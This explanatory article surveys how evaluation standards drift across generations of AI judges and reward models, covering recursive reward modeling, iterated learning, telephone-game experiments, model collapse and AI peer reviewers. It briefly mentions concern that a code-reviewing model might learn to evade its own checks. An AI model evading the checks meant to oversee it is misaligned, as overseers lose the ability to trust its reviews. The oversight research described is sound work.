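# Drift of evaluation standards across successive generations of AI evaluators

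## What does it mean for an evaluation standard to drift?

An evaluation standard defines which qualities matter to an evaluator, how much weight each one gets, and how much is enough. A teacher who marks essays has one, and so does a language model that grades another model's answers. The standard drifts when it changes gradually over successive generations of evaluators without anyone deciding to change it.

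Drift matters in artificial intelligence because developers train new systems on judgments about earlier outputs. A growing share of those judgments comes from AI systems, or from people who judge with their help. The judgments of each round of evaluators, here called an evaluator generation, help shape the next. If the standard shifts a little with each generation, the last generation's standard can be far from the first's, even if no evaluator made an identifiable mistake.

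### How models learn from judgments

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. This makes it fluent but not necessarily useful, and qualities such as helpfulness or tact are hard to write down as a formula. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind ChatGPT's success, uses human judgments instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. First, developers train a model to follow instructions. Second, they collect comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and use them to train a reward model, which scores an answer to a prompt with a single number. Third, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

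The usual reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. If two answers i and j have scores rᵢ and rⱼ, the probability that a judge prefers i is

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people actually made. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. A reward model trained on comparisons therefore learns which answers are better, and by how much, but not the threshold an answer must reach to be acceptable. The threshold has to come from somewhere else, such as pass/fail labels or a written rule. This means a standard's threshold can drift while its ranking of answers stays the same. Its weights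 can also drift, for example when polish comes to count for more and accuracy for less, and then the ranking changes.

An AI judge does the same kind of work without a separate scoring model. It is a language model that receives one or more answers and instructions for judging them, then returns a verdict in words or numbers. The instructions may include a rubric (a written list of criteria) or a set of general principles, as in Anthropic's constitutional AI. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critical study of AI judges, people use them to measure performance, improve models through rewards or feedback, and build datasets. When a verdict goes into training or a dataset, it becomes a synthetic judgment, and the next model learns from it.

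Cost creates strong pressure to use synthetic judgments. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference judgment costs about a dollar or more, and an AI judgment less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias. Bias matters more for the study of drift because noise largely averages out with enough data, while bias remains and is passed on to any model trained on the labels.

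### Why people need help with judging

Besides cost, another reason to use AI in evaluation is that people without AI help are no longer the better judges on some tasks. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini models. Human raters, who could search the web, judged whether each sentence was accurate. Their individual ratings matched the reference label 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote matched it 80.6% of the time. An AI rater with a search engine matched it 87.7% of the time.

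People still did better than the AI rater on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. The human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Accuracy was highest, at 91.3%, when the AI rated the sentences it was confident about and people rated the rest with access to the evidence the AI had found. Jain and colleagues call the general aim amplified oversight, which means using AI to extend people's ability to supervise AI, including systems that surpass human experts.

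Tasks closer to safety work can be harder still. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,957 items that included deceptive answers and unsafe plans by AI agents. Committees of three unassisted raters judged 62.5% of the items correctly, compared with 65.3% for an AI model. The team had picked tasks on which models do poorly, so these figures describe difficult cases, not average ones. But oversight is most needed on difficult cases, and neither the raters nor the model were accurate enough to handle them alone.

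### Recursive reward modeling

Proposals to use assistants trained on earlier judgments to help evaluate later systems date back to 2018. One of the clearest is *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), which starts from the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. For example, a person who cannot write a good novel may well recognise one. But people need help to evaluate some results, such as machine code, a folded protein, or a new gene whose effects on an ecosystem appear only after a delay.

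Their solution, recursive reward modeling, proceeds as follows.

1. A user judges results on a fairly simple task without help. A reward model learns from these judgments, and an agent, A₁, trains on the reward model's scores.
2. The user turns to a harder task and judges the results with A₁ as an assistant. These assisted judgments train a new reward model and a more capable agent, A₂.
3. The procedure repeats. At step k, agent Aₖ₋₁ helps the user to judge the results from which Aₖ learns.

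The help can be background information, a summary of a lot of data, or the solution to a smaller problem that the user has split off. In the novel example, assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose, so that the user doesn't have to read the whole book before giving a single reward. Each of these tasks is simpler than writing a novel, and separate rounds of reward modeling train the assistants to do them. In another example, one agent runs experiments and writes a research paper, and a second agent checks whether the experiments were sound and whether the paper reports them accurately.

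Much depends on two conditions. First, the assistant's task must be simpler and narrower than the task of the agent being trained. Otherwise, the evaluation cannot be broken down into successively easier tasks. Second, the parts of the evaluation must together cover the whole novel. If nobody assesses some aspect of it, the new agent may develop that aspect in an arbitrary direction.

Leike and colleagues acknowledged that as k increases, the user does less of the evaluation and leaves more of the detail to automated systems, once the user trusts them. They left open whether small mistakes by one agent cause larger ones in the training of the next, or whether the process could be made to correct itself. If the errors stay within bounds, they suggested, one could argue that the whole hierarchy is aligned, much as in a proof by induction, because the first agent is sound and each sound agent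 leads to another. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, condenses the procedure into a five-line algorithm and treats preventing errors from accumulating as one of the procedure's main challenges.

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues still listed recursive reward modeling among proposed oversight mechanisms, alongside AI critics and debate between AI systems. People already routinely use one part of the idea, which is to have a model help them judge another model's work. OpenAI researchers trained such critics for code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), they reported that evaluators preferred the model's critique to a human one in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors.

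By the following year this had become routine. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, reported that a model reviewed every proposed code change inside OpenAI and more than 100,000 outside changes a day, because there was too much code for people to check thoroughly. Code authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The same underlying model wrote code and reviewed it, so the team watched for signs that it was learning to evade its own checks. They could not measure this directly, but indirect indicators showed no loss of effectiveness.

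In the same work, OpenAI's developers deliberately set different thresholds for two uses. For checks during training, they accepted many false alarms to catch as many faults as possible. For the reviewer that programmers see, they wanted a comment only when its expected benefit outweighed the effort of verifying it and the damage done by a false alarm.

### Noise, error and drift

When two judgments of the same output differ, the cause may be noise, error or drift.

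Random noise is variation without a direction. An AI judge that gives an essay 7 out of 10 may give it 8 on a second run with identical instructions, because language models generate text partly at random. The standard has not changed, and the average over many runs stays the same.

An evaluator error is a judgment that is wrong by the evaluator's own current standard. For example, a fact-checker who means to pass only accurate sentences might pass one with a false date because she overlooked the page that contradicts it. She would withdraw the verdict if a colleague showed her the page. Errors can be systematic, but better evidence or more care can in principle correct them.

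Standard drift is different because the evaluator would stand by the verdict. One example comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base that averaged 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Meanwhile, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024.

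In a simple model that Chen and colleagues use to describe votes, a visitor rejects both answers when the better one, as the visitor perceives it, falls below a threshold. Under this model, the threshold rose while the ranking stayed stable. The rise also appeared when they compared votes from the same voter identifier over time, so a changing crowd cannot be the whole explanation. However, the votes do not distinguish visitors who started to demand more from those who inspected answers more closely and found more faults. The voters were also members of the public whom nobody had trained on earlier votes, so the data show a standard changing over time but not one generation of evaluators passing it to another.

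Standards can also drift towards leniency. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated research ideas in two waves. AI-generated ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second wave, but an unchanged human-written idea gained 0.44 points over the same period, which suggests the raters had become more lenient. Once the researchers subtracted each rater's own drift, the AI ideas' improvement disappeared, although the remaining estimate was imprecise.

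Drift is an unintended change in an evaluation standard that happens without notice, whether it makes the standard better or worse. A deliberate revision is not drift, and developers can announce it so that readers can allow for the change. For example, in updated safety results for its models in August 2026, OpenAI warned that its policies and graders change over time and that readers should generally not compare the new scores directly with those in earlier documents.

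### An illustration: ten small steps

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose output quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) that stays the same across generations. The first generation of evaluators passes the better half of outputs, so its threshold is the average. Each later generation ranks all outputs in the same order as the first and applies its threshold without error, but its threshold is 0.1 standard deviations lower than the previous generation's.

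| Steps from the first generation | Threshold (standard deviations from the average) | Share of outputs that pass | Agreement with the previous generation | Agreement with the first generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 50.0% | – | – |
| 1 | −0.1 | 54.0% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| 2 | −0.2 | 57.9% | 96.1% | 92.1% |
| 5 | −0.5 | 69.1% | 96.4% | 80.9% |
| 10 | −1.0 | 84.1% | 97.5% | 65.9% |

Two neighbouring generations disagree only about outputs that fall between their thresholds. At the first step, these make up 4% of all outputs, so the two generations agree on 96%. Over ten steps, these differences add up to 34% of outputs. The pass rate climbs from 50% to 84%, and the first and last generations agree on only 66% of outputs.

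Agreement between neighbouring evaluators rises from 96.0% to 97.5% because the threshold moves into a part of the bell curve with fewer outputs. A developer tracking this figure would conclude that the evaluators were becoming more consistent. A 4% difference between one evaluator and the next would also cause little alarm, given that about a quarter of individual human ratings differed from the reference label in the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues.

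Real evaluators are noisy, so their disagreements run in both directions. Without that noise, a careful auditor might notice that the newer generation passes outputs the older one failed and never the reverse. If each generation grades its own batch of 500 outputs, chance alone typically moves the gap between their pass rates by about three percentage points, so a true shift of four points does not stand out. The agreement rate doesn't show the direction of disagreements either. The developer therefore cannot detect the drift by checking each evaluator against the one before, however many times they repeat the check, and has to compare against a fixed reference instead.

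The illustration also bears on the inductive argument for recursive reward modeling, which relies on a property passing undiminished from each step to the next. Here, each generation agrees with its predecessor on at least 96% of outputs, but that does not ensure agreement with the first generation. A bound on the change at each step limits the total change only if the changes shrink quickly enough or cancel each other out. Adding more judges from the same lineage does not help either. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language model evaluation, uses the term "meta-evaluation drift" for chains of AI judges that become consistent with each other while moving away from human judgment, and concludes that agreement among model judges is not sufficient validation.

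### How one generation shapes the next

The illustration assumes that each threshold is lower than the last. In practice, one generation of evaluators can influence the next in four ways.

One generation of evaluators influences the next most directly through the labels it leaves as training data. A reward model or AI judge trained on its predecessor's verdicts learns the predecessor's standard, plus whatever its own training and design add. Research on iterated learning, in which each learner is trained on data the previous one produced, studies this process in isolation.

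A generation of evaluators also changes the outputs that later generations will judge. Developers train models to produce what the current evaluators reward, so faults those evaluators penalize become rarer and features they score highly become common. The next evaluators then learn what a normal or poor answer looks like from a different mix of outputs. This can happen even if they have no access to earlier labels.

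Evaluation standards can also pass from one generation to the next through the help that AI gives human raters, which recursive reward modeling includes by design. An assistant that summarises a long answer or points out its flaws influences which features the rater notices, and it will have learned from earlier judgments what to point out. A developer may file the resulting label as human data because a person gave it, but part of the standard behind it came from the assistant.

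Finally, a generation can pass on its interpretation of written criteria. A rubric may require an answer to be "clear" or "sufficiently supported" without specifying how much support is sufficient. Evaluators decide this case by case, and the next generation learns what the words mean from their verdicts. Later evaluators can therefore apply the rubric differently even if its text stays the same.

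These routes can operate at the same time, and one model may be involved in all of them. For example, the same model might label training data, assist the human raters and interpret the rubric. If the raters' verdicts match the model's, its assistance may have influenced them, so a developer cannot treat the agreement as independent confirmation that the standard has not changed.

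## What happens to a standard passed down a chain of learners?

In 1932 the English psychologist Frederic Bartlett ran experiments that resembled the children's game of telephone. He gave a person a story or a picture to study, asked them to reproduce it from memory, and gave the reproduction to the next person. Bartlett concluded that the material gradually changed to fit the expectations of the people who passed it on. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) describes his chains as a way to expose hidden human biases. But Bartlett did not separately measure what people expected of a story, so nobody could check his explanation.

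Bartlett's chains were an early form of iterated learning, and evaluators can pass a standard down a chain in the same way. The illustration of ten small steps assumed that the threshold moved in the same direction every time. According to the theory of iterated learning, this might happen if all the learners share a bias, because each would then shift the threshold the same way.

### Why the chain settles on the prior

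The central result comes from Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*. They wanted to explain why human languages resemble each other, but their mathematics applies to anything a learner infers from examples, including a standard passed down a chain of judges.

1. A new judge starts with a prior, which gives each possible standard h a probability P(h) before the judge has seen any verdicts.
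2. The judge sees data d, the verdicts of its predecessor, and updates by Bayes' rule: P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d). The result is the posterior probability of each standard.
3. The judge adopts one standard at random, in proportion to the posterior probabilities. A standard with a posterior probability of 70% has a 70% chance of being chosen.
4. The judge evaluates new outputs by that standard, and its verdicts become the next judge's data.

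Griffiths and Kalish prefer to think of the prior as the amount of evidence a learner needs before it adopts a hypothesis, whatever the reason, so it doesn't have to be a belief that anyone could state. For an AI judge, the reasons would include its architecture, the training method and the text it learned from before it saw any verdicts.

Each judge's standard depends only on the previous judge's standard, plus chance. Mathematicians call such a sequence a Markov chain, and under mild conditions it approaches a fixed long-run distribution from any starting point. Griffiths and Kalish proved that this distribution is the prior. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose that some generation's standards already follow the prior. Its verdicts then appear with probability P(d), the sum of P(d | h) P(h) over all standards, which is exactly how often a learner with that prior would expect to see them.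 The probability that the next judge adopts standard i is therefore

Σ P(i | d) P(d) = Σ P(d | i) P(i) = P(i),

where both sums run over all possible sets of verdicts. The first step is Bayes' rule, and the second holds because the probabilities P(d | i) add up to 1. Once the chain has reached the prior, it stays there.

The first judge's verdicts enter the chain only once, while the prior affects the outcome at every step. The original standard therefore fades, however good it was. Each judge draws the correct conclusion from its evidence and its prior, so the outcome counts as drift rather than an accumulation of evaluator errors.

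One condition is that all the judges share the same prior and learn in the same way. Another is that the chain can move from any standard to any other. The second condition fails if the verdicts always reveal the predecessor's standard beyond doubt, because each judge then copies it and the first standard never changes.

### A strict judge and a lenient one

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly the original standard can disappear. Suppose there are only two possible standards, strict and lenient. A strict judge passes a borderline answer with probability 0.3, and a lenient judge with probability 0.7. Every new judge starts with a prior of 0.6 for the lenient standard and learns from a single verdict on a borderline answer.

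After a pass, the probability of the lenient standard rises to 0.42 / 0.54, or about 0.78. After a fail, it drops to 0.18 / 0.46, or about 0.39. When the first judge is strict, the next judge sees a pass with probability 0.3 and a fail with probability 0.7, so its chance of becoming lenient is 0.3 × 0.78 + 0.7 × 0.39, or 0.507. Repeating the calculation gives the first two columns of figures in the table. In the last column, each judge sees ten borderline verdicts instead of one.

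| Generations after the first judge | Chance of a lenient judge: strict start, one verdict | Lenient start, one verdict | Strict start, ten verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.507 | 0.662 | 0.163 |
| 2 | 0.586 | 0.610 | 0.282 |
| 3 | 0.598 | 0.601 | 0.369 |
| 10 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.575 |

With one verdict per generation, it hardly matters after three generations whether the first judge was strict or lenient. The figure of 0.6 describes the judges across many such chains. In any one chain, each judge is either strict or lenient, and in the long run about 41% of judges have a different standard from their predecessor. A developer with a single line of evaluators would see the standard switch back and forth, and would need records of many generations to notice that it was lenient more often than strict.

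More evidence slows the process but doesn't change where it ends. In *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning*, an earlier and shorter version of the analysis, Griffiths and Kalish (2005) found that the chain converges faster when the data are less informative. With ten verdicts per generation, the chain in the example takes 13 generations to come within 0.01 of the prior. With a hundred, it would take roughly 15,000 generations to get halfway, so the strict standard would be safe for practical purposes.

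Developers train evaluators on thousands of labels, but only some of those labels carry information about the threshold. In Griffiths and Kalish's model, cases on which both languages agree leave the learner's prior unchanged. The equivalent for judges is an answer so good or so bad that strict and lenient judges give it the same verdict. If 99 of a hundred verdicts concern such clear cases, the whole set carries only as much information about strictness as the one borderline verdict. How well a standard is protected therefore depends on the number of labels on cases where standards differ, and a large dataset may have few of them.

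Chazelle and Wang proved that, for any discrete class of languages, a slight, steady increase in the length of training sessions is enough to keep a chain of learners from losing what its first member knew. In the example, the chance of a switch falls steeply as borderline verdicts are added, so if each generation sees somewhat more of them than the last, later switches become too rare to matter. The result fits a choice between separate standards better than it fits a threshold that can slide by any amount.

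### When learners pick the likelier standard

The judges so far have chosen a standard at random, in proportion to its posterior probability. A judge could instead always adopt the more probable standard. This maximises its chance of matching its predecessor's standard, but over a chain it can turn a mild preference into a rule without exceptions.

Suppose the prior for the lenient standard is 0.75, and its posterior probability is 0.875 after a pass and 0.5625 after a fail. A judge that picks the likelier standard therefore becomes lenient whichever result it sees. The strict standard disappears in one generation and never comes back, whereas judges that sample from the posterior would still be strict a quarter of the time.

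With a weaker prior, the outcome depends on which answers the judges see. The table shows the long-run share of lenient judges in the example, calculated using Griffiths and Kalish's formulas for two languages, with one verdict per generation.

| Prior for the lenient standard | Judges sample | Judges pick the likelier standard, all answers borderline | Judges pick the likelier standard, half the answers borderline |
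|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 51% | 50% | 81% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 50% | 81% |
| 0.69 | 69% | 50% | 81% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 100% | 100% |

When all the answers are borderline and the prior is below 0.7, one verdict outweighs the prior, so the judge follows the verdict and the chain ends at an even split between strict and lenient judges. When half the answers are clear cases, the judge often learns nothing about strictness and falls back on the standard its prior favours. A prior of 0.51 then produces lenient judges 81% of the time, the same as a prior of 0.69. Griffiths and Kalish point out that a weak preference can have the same effect as a strong one here, because all that matters is which hypothesis has the higher prior.

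They also showed that more data makes the favoured hypotheses less dominant in such chains, but not in chains where learners sample. The learning rule therefore determines whether extra data can change the final result or only delay it.

### Tests on people and on small neural networks

The proof assumes ideal learners, so in 2007 psychologists tested its prediction on 288 undergraduates in Louisiana, arranged in 32 chains of nine. On each training trial, a student saw a horizontal bar, set the height of a vertical one to match a hidden rule, and then saw the correct height. After 50 of these trials, the student took a test without feedback, and the test answers became the training data for the next student in the chain. The first student in each chain learned one of four rules: height rising with width, height falling with width, a U-shaped curve, or random pairs.

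Unlike Bartlett, the experimenters knew in advance what people were inclined to conclude. In earlier studies, people's first guesses had fitted a rising straight line, and such lines took the least training to learn. In 28 of the 32 chains, the answers converged on a rising straight line within a few generations, even where the first student had learned random pairs. Three chains settled on a falling line and one did not settle. A prior that strongly favours rising lines but still allows others would produce roughly this result, although 32 chains are too few to establish the exact proportions.

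Artificial neural networks behave in a similar way, even though they aren't designed as Bayesian learners. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a simulation in which simple networks learned quantifiers, words such as "some" or "most", over 300 generations of ten networks each. Individual networks learn a quantifier slightly more easily if it is monotone. "At least three" is monotone because adding more items of the right kind can never make it false. The first generation started with random meanings, but the slight individual bias grew over the generations until the networks were producing monotone quantifiers.

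### Language models play telephone

Early experiments with language models resembled Bartlett's method more than the Bayesian one. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave a model a text written by a person and told it to rephrase the text, continue it or take inspiration from it. A fresh copy of the model then did the same with the result, and so on for 50 steps. They used 20 starting texts and six models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and ran each combination five times. At every step they measured the text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

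They then asked how much the starting text still mattered at the end. For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicts the final value from the initial one:

final value = I + s × initial value.

The initial differences between texts disappear if the slope s is zero and persist if it is close to 1. When s lies between −1 and 1, repeating the chain leads towards a fixed value, I / (1 − s), where I is the intercept. Perez and colleagues call this value an attractor and define its strength as 1 − |s|. Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor in this sense. The attractor was strongest for toxicity, which fell almost to zero very quickly.

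The instructions strongly affected how much the results converged. Convergence was strongest when the model was asked to continue a text, weaker when it took inspiration from the text, and weakest when it rephrased it. Continuing a text is the more open-ended task, and the more freedom the instruction left, the more the model's own tendencies determined the outcome. The attractors also differed between models, and fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, moved some of them.

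The result of a single step often did not predict the results later in the chain. On one task, Mistral-7B produced less toxic text than Llama3-8B after the first step, but after nine generations Llama3-8B's text was much less toxic.

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) measured the loss of facts as models translated short documents from English into another language and back, up to 100 times. In one example, a lorry driver was fined because slabs fell from his vehicle on a bend and wrecked a passing car. After ten rounds through Thai, the text said a bus was fined, and after 100 it said a small car was getting compensation for a collision with a rock.

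When Llama-3.1-8B translated news articles, factual accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by an average of 0.004 per round with French as the second language and 0.018 with Thai. In chains that mixed several languages and models, accuracy had fallen below 0.08 by the tenth round. Stricter instructions reduced the decline, and so did lowering the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. At a temperature close to zero, accuracy slipped in the first two rounds and then held steady.

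Both studies used models that are now long outdated, so the rates of loss may be different today. Also, unlike in a line of evaluators, no model in these experiments learned from its predecessor. The instructions stayed the same, and only the text changed. The experiments show that small biases can add up when models work on each other's output, but they don't show what happens when the models themselves are retrained.

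### From telephone to retraining

*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applied the theory to models that learn from data generated by earlier models. It added a phase that the basic chain lacks. Between learning from its predecessor and producing data for its successor, a model uses what it has learned, and a test removes the hypotheses that fail. The test might be feedback from people, from another model or from the outcome of a task. In an idealised case, only acceptable hypotheses remain.

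Their main proposition is that after enough generations, almost all the probability ends up on a single hypothesis, one that the prior favours among those that pass the test. If there is no test, this is the hypothesis with the highest prior probability. A test doesn't stop the chain from amplifying a bias, but it gives the developer some influence over which bias is amplified.

They observe that if two hypotheses are both good and the prior slightly favours one, the other disappears. For evaluation standards, this matters as much as the risk of bad hypotheses. A standard that rewards brief answers and one that rewards thorough answers may be equally defensible, and users may want both. A test that only removes bad standards would let both through, but the chain would still lose one.

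The proposition assumes that each model picks the most probable hypothesis. Griffiths and Kalish reach a weaker conclusion for such learners, finding that the chain clusters around the hypothesis the prior favours but that some variation remains. The two-judge example ends at an even split when the prior is 0.6 and all the answers are borderline. With little data per generation, the proposition is better read as a tendency than a guarantee.

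Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't fit every real training method. It assumes that all generations start with the same knowledge and pass on examples. It doesn't directly match methods in which one model grades another, although Ren and colleagues suggest treating the grades as part of the data. It also doesn't strictly cover a strong model that learns from a weaker one.

### Ten generations, with and without a filter

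When models train repeatedly on their own output, rare words and constructions disappear and the text becomes less varied, which researchers call model collapse. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) asked whether the theory of iterated learning could predict what is lost and in what order. They ran ten generations with two models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the next model trained on them. Every generation started from the same base model, so changes could pass to the next generation only through the data. This closely matches the theory's assumption that all learners share a prior.

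The experiment had three conditions. In the first, all the passages went on to the next generation. In the second, a random 70% did. In the third, a separate, larger model scored the passages on three tasks, and the highest-scoring 70% went on. The tasks tested whether a reader could answer questions from the passage, whether its statements were consistent with each other, and whether a summary kept its meaning.

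The most informative measure was systematicity, the degree to which sentences with similar meanings also have similar grammatical structures. For LLaMA-2, it started at 0.41. Without a filter, it rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. The random filter had no detectable effect, and systematicity ended at 0.33. With the task filter, it ended at 0.48. Since both filters removed the same share of passages, the difference between their results must come from which passages they kept.

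The starting data mattered little in the long run. Guo and colleagues repeated the unfiltered run with artificial text made as regular as possible. Systematicity began higher, at 0.52, but ended at 0.33, close to the result for natural text. Reducing the number of passages to a tenth moved the peak from the third generation to the first or second. Both findings agree with the theory, in which the influence of the starting point fades and having less data speeds up the process.

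A developer who stopped measuring after the third generation would have seen only the rise and wrongly concluded that training the model on its own output improved it. Ren and colleagues' theory predicts steady amplification, so it doesn't account for this reversal. Guo and colleagues attribute it to a reorganisation of the language during fine-tuning, before the prior's influence becomes dominant.

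The task filter did not prevent all drift. In a test set of English verbs, the share of regular forms rose from 62% to 87% without a filter, as forms such as "wringed" replaced forms such as "wrung". With the task filter, it still rose to 71%. The three tasks hardly depend on whether a verb is irregular, so the filter selected only weakly for irregular forms. A selection test seems to protect the qualities it measures, and other qualities only to the extent that they correlate with those.

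The filter is the most interesting part of the design for a line of evaluators, but also the least realistic, because the scoring model stayed the same for all ten generations. It supplied a fixed standard from outside the chain while the models that wrote the text changed. If the developers had retrained the scoring model on its own earlier scores, it would have become a second chain, with no fixed standard to keep its scores from drifting. Separate experiments on AI reviewers trained on AI reviews examine that case.

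### How well does the theory fit AI evaluators?

Real evaluators violate most of the theory's assumptions to some degree. Some violations only make its predictions less precise, while others change the standard the chain ends up with.

Neural networks are not ideal Bayesian learners. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) warns that ignoring this difference can turn iterated learning into a degenerative process in which models forget the true distribution of the data, so a chain of networks might end up somewhere worse than its prior. Guo and colleagues call their own use of the theory a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence. Still, the networks in the quantifier simulations and the retrained language models both moved in the direction the theory predicts, so the predicted direction looks more reliable than the exact end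 point.

It is also unclear whether AI evaluators sample a standard or pick the likelier one. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) distinguishes the two patterns in language models, because a chain of learners converges to their prior only if they sample. An AI judge can do some of each. It may choose the words of its verdict partly at random, but training leaves it with a single set of weights, and Griffiths and Kalish note that the usual training methods for neural networks can be interpreted as a search for the most probable hypothesis. If picking describes AI judges better than sampling does, developers should expect weak preferences to grow, and the two-judge table suggests that they could grow a lot.

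*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* uses this effect to measure a model's priors. A model makes an estimate, receives data generated from that estimate, makes a new estimate, and so on, until its answers reflect what it was inclined to say before seeing any data. Researchers have used such chains to study how models judge proportions, causal strength and everyday quantities. A developer could run a similar chain on a candidate judge before any training to see whether its verdicts tend towards strictness or leniency. The result would be reliable only to the extent that the model samples its answers from its posterior distribution, as the method assumes.

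**A changed base model.** Developers often replace the model underlying their evaluators, and the new one may have a different prior. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) tested three small models on a cipher task whose prompt gave no real information about the answer. Each model favoured different answers, even the two from the same family. In the two-judge example, suppose the chain has settled at 0.6 and the next judge comes from a new base model with a prior of 0.8 for leniency. With one verdict to learn from, that judge's chance of being lenient rises to 0.78. Most of the change happens in a single generation, and a developer could easily mistake it for an effect of the new labels. If the developer changes models every generation, the chain has no single prior to settle on.

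**Structure in the world.** The prior alone determines the end point only if learners are right about how their data arise. Griffiths and Kalish assume that each learner knows how likely a given language is to produce the data. Judges may be wrong about this, for example because the answers they grade have improved. Suppose borderline answers get better, so that a strict judge now passes 50% of them and a lenient judge 90%. New judges still expect rates of 30% and 70%, so they take the extra passes as a sign of leniency. With the same prior of 0.6 and one verdict per generation, the long-run chance of a lenient judge is then 0.69 rather than 0.6, even though only the answers have changed. Selection by an outside test, as in the ten-generation study, can also affect the result.

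**Many sources.** In the basic model, each judge learns from one predecessor. Griffiths and Kalish extended the result to a large population in which each learner takes its data from a randomly chosen member. The share of learners with each hypothesis converges to the same distribution as in the basic model, so adding judges does not by itself preserve a standard. This result still assumes that all learners share a prior and that all data comes from inside the population. Developers usually combine labels from several models, from people and from earlier rounds. Labels from outside the chain, such as fresh human judgments, add information about the intended standard at every generation, so the first judge's verdicts are no longer the only evidence for it. How much these labels help depends on how many concern the disputed cases, and on whether the people who wrote them had help from a model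 in the same line.

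## What happens when AI evaluators are trained on AI judgments?

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference, publishes its peer reviews, and developers train AI reviewers on them. Some human reviewers now use AI, so an AI system's judgments can end up in the next AI reviewer's training data. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) recreated this loop under controlled conditions in *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*. Unlike in the games of telephone, each model in their experiment learned from its predecessor's judgments.

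### A chain of AI reviewers

Ho and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small general-purpose language model, on the official ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2023 to produce a reviewer model, M₁. M₁ then reviewed papers from 2024. The team mixed these synthetic reviews with official ones from the same year to make four training sets that were 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% synthetic. They trained M₁ further on each set, producing four versions of the next reviewer, M₂.

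The four versions had the same starting point, number of reviews and training settings, and differed only in the source of the reviews. The team kept 2,000 papers out of all training and had each version review them three times. They write "official" rather than "human" because some conference reviewers may have used AI, so even the 0% version may have learned from a few AI judgments.

On the conference's recent forms, a 3 is a rejection and a 6 is just above the acceptance threshold. The 66% version gave results similar to those of the 33% and 100% versions shown here.

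| Share of synthetic reviews | Ratings of 3 | Ratings of 6 | Entropy of ratings | Distance between reviews of the same paper | Spread of reviews across papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.1% | 33.4% | 2.31 | 0.159 | 0.609 |
| 33% | 8.9% | 43.3% | 2.14 | 0.153 | 0.584 |
| 100% | 11.2% | 40.0% | 2.18 | 0.142 | 0.579 |

Entropy measures how evenly a reviewer uses the rating scale, and is zero for a reviewer that gives every paper the same rating. The fall from 2.31 to 2.14 is equivalent to going from five equally common ratings to about 4.4. The official reviews have an entropy of 2.38.

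For the last two columns, the team converted each review into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how far apart the lists were. With fully synthetic training, independent reviews of the same paper became about 11% more similar, and reviews of different papers about 5% less varied. In one example, the 0% version's review of a paper on video generation listed several separate weaknesses, such as missing comparisons with recent methods. The 100% version's review included the criticism that the method combined existing ones twice, and the criticism that the results were not convincing enough three times.

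### Lower standards or less variety?

Ratings changed most at the lowest synthetic share. Ratings of 6 became 9.9 percentage points more common when a third of the reviews were synthetic, compared with 6.6 points when all the reviews were synthetic. About five-sixths of the loss of variety across papers had also occurred when a third were synthetic. Only the similarity between reviews of the same paper grew steadily with the synthetic share.

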